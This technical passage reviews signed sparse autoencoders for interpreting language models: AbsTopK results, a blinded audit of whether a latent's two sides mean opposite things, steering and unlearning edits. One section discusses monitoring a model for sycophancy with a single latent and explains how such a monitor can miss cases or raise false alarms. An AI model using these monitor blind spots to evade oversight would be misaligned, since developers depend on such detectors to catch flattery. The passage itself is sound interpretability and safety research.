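All of these shares are far above 0.29%, and Wieciech and colleagues conclude that signed latents save parameters in practice. However, they warn that the share measures how the autoencoder uses its capacity, not what the two signs mean. It can be higher than the true fraction of opposite features because unrelated features can share a latent. It can also be lower, because the autoencoder can split a real pair between two latents, and the share misses a real axis if one end is too rare. In their blinded audit, a judge could seldom identify the meanings of a latent's two sides as opposites.

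A latent counts as two-sided even if it is positive on a million tokens and negative on 32. Replacing such a latent with a non-negative one might barely reduce accuracy, so a high share of two-sided latents doesn't mean that a non-negative dictionary would need that many extra latents and their parameters.

### AbsTopK on synthetic and real data

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) arrived at signed latents while working on another problem, the inconsistency between autoencoders trained on the same data. They call an autoencoder identifiable if repeated training gives nearly the same directions and activations, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

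They list three obstacles to this: opposite pairs, directions that overlap too much, and encoders that are too simple to find the best code. AbsTopK addresses the first. Nelson and colleagues then added a penalty on overlapping directions and, in a final version, an encoder that works in several steps.

They tested the four versions on two kinds of synthetic data and two kinds of real activations. For the synthetic data, they made vectors of 768 numbers from 4,096 known directions, which were either independent or clustered. They drew the coefficients from a Gaussian distribution and kept the largest in absolute value, so about half were negative. The real activations came from layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M and from the image model DINOv2. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, with 40 active on each input.

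| Autoencoder | Error, independent synthetic directions | Error, clustered synthetic directions | Error, Pythia-160M | Error, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.357 | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.303 | 0.177 | 0.235 |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.179 | 0.237 |
| Overlap penalty and multi-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.148 | 0.191 |

Nelson and colleagues report that AbsTopK cut the error on the synthetic data by around 30 to 40%, but their figures give reductions of 29% for independent directions and 15% for clustered ones. On real activations, AbsTopK's error was 7% higher than TopK's for Pythia-160M and 8% higher for DINOv2. AbsTopK also scored lower than TopK on the two tests that set latents to zero, with 0.330 against 0.381 for spurious correlation removal and 0.031 against 0.043 for targeted probe perturbation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments,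 AbsTopK had scored higher on both tests in all eight settings.

AbsTopK was more stable across training runs, however. Nelson and colleagues matched the latents of two runs and compared which ones were active on the same token. For Pythia-160M, 40% of the latents active in at least one run were active in both with TopK, compared with 63% with AbsTopK. On the independent synthetic directions, the overlap was 11% with TopK and 49% with AbsTopK. One likely reason is that 4,096 signed directions have 8,192 ends, and a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents can cover only half of them, so two runs could easily cover different halves.

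### Making the codes more stable

A stable dictionary isn't enough if several codes rebuild the same vector, as they can when latents with opposite directions partly cancel. Work on sparse coding rules out such cases with the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for every sufficiently sparse code $z$,

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

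for some small $\delta$. In words, the rebuilt vector $Dz$ must have about the same length as the code. An opposite pair violates this, because activations of 1 and 1 cancel and give a vector of length zero.

There are too many combinations of 40 latents out of 4,096 to check them all, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for combinations that the data activate. They prove that two training runs must give nearly the same directions and codes if the property holds, the reconstruction error is small, and the data are varied enough.

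Their overlap penalty encourages this property. For two unit-length directions, it equals the squared cosine between them, so it is 1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On each token, they apply it to the 80 latents with the largest absolute values before the cut-off, twice as many as the autoencoder keeps.

The penalty reduced overlap in both models, but agreement between training runs rose from 52% to 59% for DINOv2 and fell from 63% to 53% for Pythia-160M. When Nelson and colleagues kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best code, agreement on Pythia-160M rose from 40% to 47%. The penalty therefore seems to have improved the dictionary in a way that the simple encoder could not use.

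The multi-step encoder should help with that problem. It starts from $z^{(0)} = 0$ and repeats the following update five times:

$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\left(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\right)$$

The first step is an ordinary AbsTopK encoder. In later steps, the learned matrix $S$ can correct for overlap between the latents that are already active. The proximal gradient method would use $I - D^\top D$ instead of $S$.

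This encoder had the lowest error on both synthetic and real data, 11 to 12% below TopK on the two real models. But the activations became less stable, and agreement on Pythia-160M fell to 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training difficulties. The lower error may not come from negative activations, because none of the four versions combines the new encoder with non-negative latents. The encoder may also be much larger. If $S$ is a full matrix, it has about 17 million entries, compared with about 6 million weights in the rest of the autoencoder.

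### Why the AbsTopK results disagree

The coefficients in the synthetic data are signed by design, which explains the ranking there. The disagreement about real activations is harder to explain because the two studies differed in several ways.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per dimension | 16 | 5.3 |
| Active latents | About 10% of the dimensions, and fewer in some tests | About 5% of the dimensions |
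| Training vectors | About 123 million, if the batch size counts tokens | 512 million for the language model |
| Measures against dead latents | None reported | Auxiliary loss |

The number of directions per parameter does not explain the disagreement. In both studies AbsTopK had as many latents as TopK, so it had twice as many directions. This should help most when latents are scarce, yet AbsTopK did worse than TopK in the study with the smaller dictionaries. At equal L0, the signed code also needs slightly more bits. Specifying which 40 of 4,096 latents are active takes about 321 bits, and specifying their signs takes another 40.

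The form of the encoder is also an unlikely cause, because each study used the same kind of encoder for both TopK and AbsTopK. But encoders can matter a lot in other comparisons. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, Wieciech and colleagues measured an R-squared of 0.666 for AbsTopK with its usual encoder, compared with 0.711 for the non-negative gated autoencoder. When they kept the selection by absolute value but used the encoder and activation sizes from their own design, R-squared rose by 0.058 to 0.724. That gain is nearly twice the difference between their signed and non-negative gated autoencoders.

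The remaining possible explanation is the training procedure, which Nelson and colleagues also suspect. If many of Zhu and colleagues' TopK latents died, AbsTopK may have outperformed TopK mainly because fewer of its latents did, as seems to have happened with the signed gated autoencoder on MLP outputs. AbsTopK had almost no dead latents on the MLP outputs and residual streams that Wieciech and colleagues studied. Nelson and colleagues' auxiliary loss and longer training would have reduced this advantage. Zhu and colleagues don't report dead latents, so this is a conjecture.

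AbsTopK may also have a disadvantage when most features are one-sided. Suppose a feature is absent, but interference from other features gives its latent a value of −3. TopK discards this value, but AbsTopK keeps it over a correct value of 2 on another latent, using up one of its $k$ places. A TopK encoder can also use a negative bias to keep an absent feature's latent inactive, but in AbsTopK a large negative bias would activate the latent. This would explain why AbsTopK does well on symmetric synthetic data and worse on some real activations, although neither study tested it. The sign-aware gated autoencoder can avoid the problem by setting a latent's negative threshold so low that its activations never reach it.

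A direct test would train AbsTopK and a TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents using the same procedure, and count the dead latents in both. The larger TopK autoencoder can represent everything AbsTopK can, so if its error were still higher, the cause would have to be its training.

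## Whether the two sides of a latent mean opposite things

Researchers can study what the two signs of a latent mean by reading the texts that activate each side, or by changing the latent's value and observing the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues did both with the same latents. The texts on the two sides rarely had opposite meanings, but raising and lowering a latent's value usually had opposite effects on the output.

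### One latent for "man" and "woman"

Zhu and colleagues illustrate AbsTopK with a single trained latent that represents both "man" and "woman". They generated pairs of sentences that differed only in that word, and the latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

It does not show how common such latents are. An AbsTopK dictionary for Qwen3-4B has 40,960 latents, and a search through that many could easily turn up one with opposite signs on any two words. Adding more sentence pairs is of limited help, because each pair contains the same two words in otherwise identical text. A latent that had nothing to do with gender but responded differently to these two words could have opposite signs on every pair. Pairs such as "king" and "queen" would be a better test, as would ordinary text whose words the researcher had not chosen.

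In other illustrated latents, the two sides are plainly not opposites. Wieciech and colleagues' motivating example is a latent from the attention output of Pythia-1B. Its positive side is active on text about groups campaigning for education reform, and its negative side on text about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. They warn that they selected their examples and that these are not evidence that latents generally have opposed meanings. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) plots the first four latents of a different kind of autoencoder to avoid cherry-picking. One is active on words such as "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other. Four latents are too few to estimate how often the two sides are opposites.

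### A blinded audit of 150 latents

Wieciech and colleagues estimated the rate with a blinded audit. At each of their six sites, they sampled 25 latents that were active with both signs from the half-width signed autoencoder (L0 of about 64), for a total of 150. The sample covered latents with balanced and unbalanced signs, frequent and rare activation, and good and poor calibration. They fixed the sampling seed before looking at any of the texts.

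For each side of a latent, they collected 12 excerpts, eight from the strongest activations and four chosen at random from all the activations on that side. Each excerpt included up to 31 tokens before and after the one that activated the latent. They highlighted that token but removed the activation values. Two language models then served as judges. For each judge, they separately shuffled the excerpts and randomly swapped the positive and negative sides. Each judge described both sides, then chose one of four verdicts: opposite, same subject but not opposite, unrelated, or unclear.

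The judges also rated several controls. One set paired sides from different latents at random, and another consisted of AbsTopK latents. A third contained pairs of latents from a non-negative gated autoencoder, matched so that their directions were as close to opposite as possible.

| Material | Number sampled | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides of a signed gated latent | 150 | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 30 | 59% |
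| Two non-negative latents with nearly opposite directions | 30 | 63% |
| Two sides from different latents, paired at random | 30 | 65% |

The judges found opposite meanings in 2 of the 135 signed latents with a consensus verdict (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%). They found none among the random pairings, and opposition was also rare in the other two groups. Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that signed latents would show opposite meanings more often than random pairings, but the data did not support it. In one exception, the two sides of a latent from the residual stream of Pythia-1B separated plural nouns for concrete, countable things from plural nouns for abstract ones. Both judges described this contrast independently.

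### How much the judges could have missed

The two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Both recognised all four of the clear opposites that Wieciech and colleagues had included as a check. Four items are a weak check, because a judge that recognised only half of all opposites would still get all four right one time in 16. If the judges did miss half, the true rate would be about 3%, and the upper limit would rise from 4.7% to about 9%. Opposites among real latents may also be less clear than those in the check.

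Another check split the excerpts from one side of a latent into two halves, which should look related. The judges saw a connection in only 75% of these 12 items, so some of the "unrelated" verdicts on signed latents may be due to excerpts that were hard to interpret. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the signed latents, or about 54 of the 150. Even if both latents judged to have opposite sides were among these 54, they would make up only about 4% of them.

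The low rate of opposites is more informative than the comparison with random pairings. Finding no opposites in 30 random pairings is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, so the audit cannot show whether signed latents do slightly better than chance. For the "unrelated" verdicts, the margin of error on 30 items is about 17 percentage points. The audit does show that a researcher who picks a two-sided latent from these autoencoders should not expect its sides to be recognisable opposites. The share with opposite sides is probably even lower among all latents, because the sample excluded one-sided ones.

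### Changing the output in both directions

Wieciech and colleagues then intervened on 146 of the 150 latents. If latent $i$ has the activation $a_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$, changing its value to $a^*$ gives

$$x' = x + (a^* - a_i)\,d_i$$

They used seven target values across the latent's usual negative and positive range, in 12 new contexts for each latent. For each target they measured the change in the log-probability of every possible next token. Let $\Delta_+$ be the list of changes at the most positive target and $\Delta_-$ the list at the most negative one. Their sign-consistency score is

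$$\mathrm{SCS} = -\mathrm{corr}(\Delta_+, \Delta_-)$$

A score of 1 means the two edits have exactly opposite effects on the vocabulary, apart from their size, and a score of −1 means they have the same effect.

| Edit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Signed gated latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97, depending on the site |
| Signed gated latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
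| Adding and subtracting a random direction of equal length | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Driving a near-opposite pair of non-negative latents in opposition | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The signed gated latents averaged 0.83. Their effect grew fairly steadily with the target value, and side effects on the model's loss were small. With a random direction, both edits only made the predictions worse, and in similar ways.

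One way to interpret the score is to divide the output changes into a part that reverses when the edit reverses and a part that stays the same. If $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ have equal variance, the reversing part accounts for a share $(1 + \mathrm{SCS})/2$ of the variance. This calculation, which is an inference from the published scores, puts the reversing share at about 92% for the average trained signed latent, compared with 26 to 33% for a random direction.

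### Opposite effects from unrelated sides

A latent can have a high score even if its two sides are unrelated. Suppose one line in the model represents Hebrew script at its positive end and barometric pressure at its negative end, and a token has the coefficient $h = 1$. A researcher changes $h$ to 2 or −2. The table shows how the output scores of a Hebrew letter and the word "barometer" change, assuming the rest of a large vocabulary is unaffected.

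| How the model reads the line | Change when $h$ becomes 2 | Change when $h$ becomes −2 | SCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew $= h$, barometer $= -h$ | (1, −1) | (−3, 3) | 1 |
| Hebrew $= \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, barometer $= \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | 0.45 |

In the first row, the score is perfect because the readout is linear. The final step of a language model is also linear apart from a rescaling, so adding a direction that reaches it unchanged raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, and subtracting the direction does the reverse. In the second row, the score is still positive even though the model reads two separate one-sided features.

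The audit and the interventions are compatible because the judges compared the texts that activate each side of the latent, while the interventions compared the effects of pushing it in each direction. The neuron that promotes or suppresses the word "again" showed the same combination of results.

Non-negativity alone cannot explain why the pairs of non-negative latents scored lower, because if two latents have exactly opposite directions, raising the second has the same effect as giving a signed latent a negative value. Perhaps the directions were not close enough to opposite, or the edits were too large for the output to respond linearly. The random directions support the second possibility, because adding and subtracting the same vector are exactly opposite edits and still gave negative scores. These 30 pairs did not behave like single axes, but a better-matched pair might.

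A useful extra control would be to subtract an ordinary one-sided latent's direction until its coefficient was well below zero. If this also gave scores around 0.8, a high score would show that the model uses the direction, but not that the latent has two meaningful sides.

### Why recognisable opposites were rare

Wieciech and colleagues suggest that most two-sided latents hold unrelated features because the training loss does not depend on whether a person would call two features opposites. The audit fits this explanation well, since the judges called the two sides unrelated about as often as they did for random pairings. The toy networks, in which independent features ended up on one line, also fit it.

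Some latents may instead have opposite sides that the judges could not recognise. Judges cannot tell from an excerpt of up to 63 tokens how far into a long document it occurs, so a latent for early and late positions would probably look to them like a mixture of unrelated subjects. The same could happen with a latent that marks which of two topics is active in a particular text. This could explain some of the latents that the judges found hard to interpret, but no direct evidence shows that it explains most of them.

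The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters each, and the study covered only one middle layer of each. Templeton and colleagues found latents for abstract concepts such as sarcasm and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Abstract concepts often have clearer opposites than names or places do, so a signed autoencoder trained on a larger model might learn more recognisable opposites. This is a conjecture, because those latents came from a non-negative autoencoder.

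Finally, the audit tested the autoencoders' latents, which may differ from the directions the models use. If an autoencoder splits a gender axis into separate latents for man and woman, as in the earlier example with a "person" feature, the audit would miss the axis. The share of signed axes in these models could therefore be higher than the share of latents with recognisable opposites.

### Labelling and counting latents

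Templeton and colleagues illustrate each latent with examples from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly. For four latents, they also asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the activating text matched the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). These ratings test whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but they don't cover tokens where the latent is zero, which may include the concept's opposite.

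A list of a signed latent's activations ranked by absolute value is likely to show only the stronger side. In their full-width signed autoencoders, Wieciech and colleagues examined the 64 latents with the largest activations at each of the six sites. The weaker side peaked at a third or more of the stronger side's height in at most 23 of these 384 latents. A researcher who read the top texts for the other latents could miss the second side. It would be safer to label the two sides separately, using both strong and randomly chosen activations as in the audit, and only then decide whether they are related. "Man versus woman" is a reasonable label for a latent if both sides support it, but a label for the positive side is no reason to assume that the negative side means the opposite.

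The number of features in a dictionary also depends on whether researchers count latents or their active sides. The half-width signed autoencoder for the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B has 16,384 latents, about 77% of which are active on both sides, so counting each active side gives about 29,000 features. An AbsTopK autoencoder of the same width used both signs of nearly every latent at that site, so the same rule would give almost 32,800. Counting latents makes more sense if the two sides are opposites, but the audit suggests they are usually unrelated, which favors counting sides. Comparisons between signed and non-negative dictionaries should therefore state which rule they use.

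### Setting a latent to zero or below

Removing one pole of an axis is different from producing the other. The appendix by Zhu and colleagues includes a general formula for removing a direction of length one:

$$x' = x - \alpha\, d\,(d \cdot x)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the latent's contribution, because coefficients of 3 and −3 both become zero. Setting $\alpha = 2$ instead changes them to −3 and 3, which would swap the two poles.

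There is an exception when the autoencoder's bias already contains one pole. In the earlier example with mostly formal documents, the bias represented formality and a single latent represented informality. Setting that latent to zero would leave the formality in place, so the edit would make an informal text formal. It helps to check what the autoencoder reconstructs with a latent off before interpreting its removal.

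Removing a signed latent can also affect more than the researcher intended. If its positive side represents biology and its negative side represents something unrelated, setting the latent to zero throughout a text removes both. Setting only the positive values to zero, with $a' = \min(a, 0)$, would remove biology and leave the negative side unchanged.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Setting biology latents to zero was ineffective, so they had to scale the activations to negative values. Changing individual latents this way removed the models' ability to answer some test questions, with minimal side effects in other subjects. Changing several latents at once could remove more topics, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of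 an existing method based on fine-tuning.

The latent may have captured only part of the concept, which is a simpler explanation than biology having an opposite that the negative values activate. Suppose the activation vector contains 4 units of a biology direction, and the autoencoder assigns 3 to the biology latent and leaves 1 in other latents or in its reconstruction error. Setting the latent to zero leaves 1 unit behind, while setting it to −1 removes the concept completely. Larger negative values might also work by disrupting the model's use of that direction. The result from Farrell and colleagues is therefore good evidence that setting a latent to zero can be too weak an intervention, but weak evidence that the latent's negative side represents an opposite concept.

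Similarly, subtracting the "happy" latent in the earlier steering test seldom made the answers sad. For non-negative autoencoders, Zhu and colleagues describe a negative value as suppressing a concept, which is a weaker claim than saying it produces the opposite. A negative value of a signed latent may introduce something unrelated, so a researcher should inspect the latent's negative side before using it to suppress a concept.

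### Monitoring a model with one latent

A developer could also use a latent as a detector while a model is running. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with a user. A hypothetical monitor based on a single non-negative sycophancy latent would probably read zero both when the model answered honestly and when it contradicted the user for no reason, so it would not detect the contradiction. The same limit applies to any two-ended quantity that a developer tracks with a single non-negative latent.

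Labelled examples of both kinds of failure would be a better way to find a second detector than choosing the latent with the most nearly opposite direction, because the judges called 63% of such pairs unrelated. The developer could also look at the latent's value before the ReLU, which can be negative. But unrelated features can also make that value negative, so this check needs testing on labelled examples too.

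A signed latent would instead cause many false alarms if the developer raised an alarm whenever its absolute value was high and its other side represented something unrelated. Basing the alarm on one sign would avoid this. Signed latents can also miss mild cases of either kind. In the signed autoencoders that Wieciech and colleagues trained, a typical latent stayed at zero over a range of gate values 7 to 12 standard deviations wide, so it was active only when its gate value was unusually high or low.

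### Sign and the gap with labelled methods

Zhu and colleagues cite AxBench, a steering benchmark from January 2025, as evidence that simpler methods such as prompting and difference-in-means can outperform sparse autoencoders. They suggest that one reason is the neglect of negative activations.

Their steering experiment gives a rough estimate of how much it matters, because TopK and AbsTopK differ mainly in whether they allow negative values. The table shows how many points AbsTopK and difference-in-means each gained over TopK on the HarmBench safety test.

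| Model and layer | Difference-in-means minus TopK | AbsTopK minus TopK | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 129% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 83% |

Signed latents closed a large share of the gap, but the gap was small because TopK steering had already raised the scores by 51 to 61 points. The experiment also used only one steering strength, so the results do not show that signed latents would close a larger gap on another benchmark.

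Sign is even less likely to explain why prompting works. In 2026 experiments by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, asking the model to express a sentiment or opinion more strongly worked far better than steering along a contrast direction. A contrast direction already has two signs, so something else must explain the difference.

There is less reason to expect signed latents to help with detecting concepts. A classifier that checks whether a text mentions biology needs only a one-sided feature, and one that separates two opposites can use two non-negative latents and give one a negative weight. On the sparse probing test, the scores Zhu and colleagues report average 0.68 for AbsTopK, 0.67 for JumpReLU and 0.66 for TopK over eight settings. This test averages each latent over all the tokens of a text, which can put signed latents at a disadvantage because activations of 2 and −2 average to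 zero, as if the latent had never been active. That is appropriate if the two sides are opposites, but it loses information if they are unrelated.

Labelled methods have another advantage that does not depend on the sign of a latent. The researcher chooses the concept and computes a direction for it, whereas an autoencoder may have no latent that matches. In the earlier example with a "person" direction $e$ and a gender direction $d$, the sparsest code has latents along $e + d$ and $e - d$. Steering with the first adds "person" along with "man", but raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount gives

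$$(e + d) - (e - d) = 2d$$

which is the contrast direction. A non-negative autoencoder can therefore provide a signed gender direction without any change to its training, as long as the researcher knows which two latents to combine. Finding them will usually require labelled examples of both poles.
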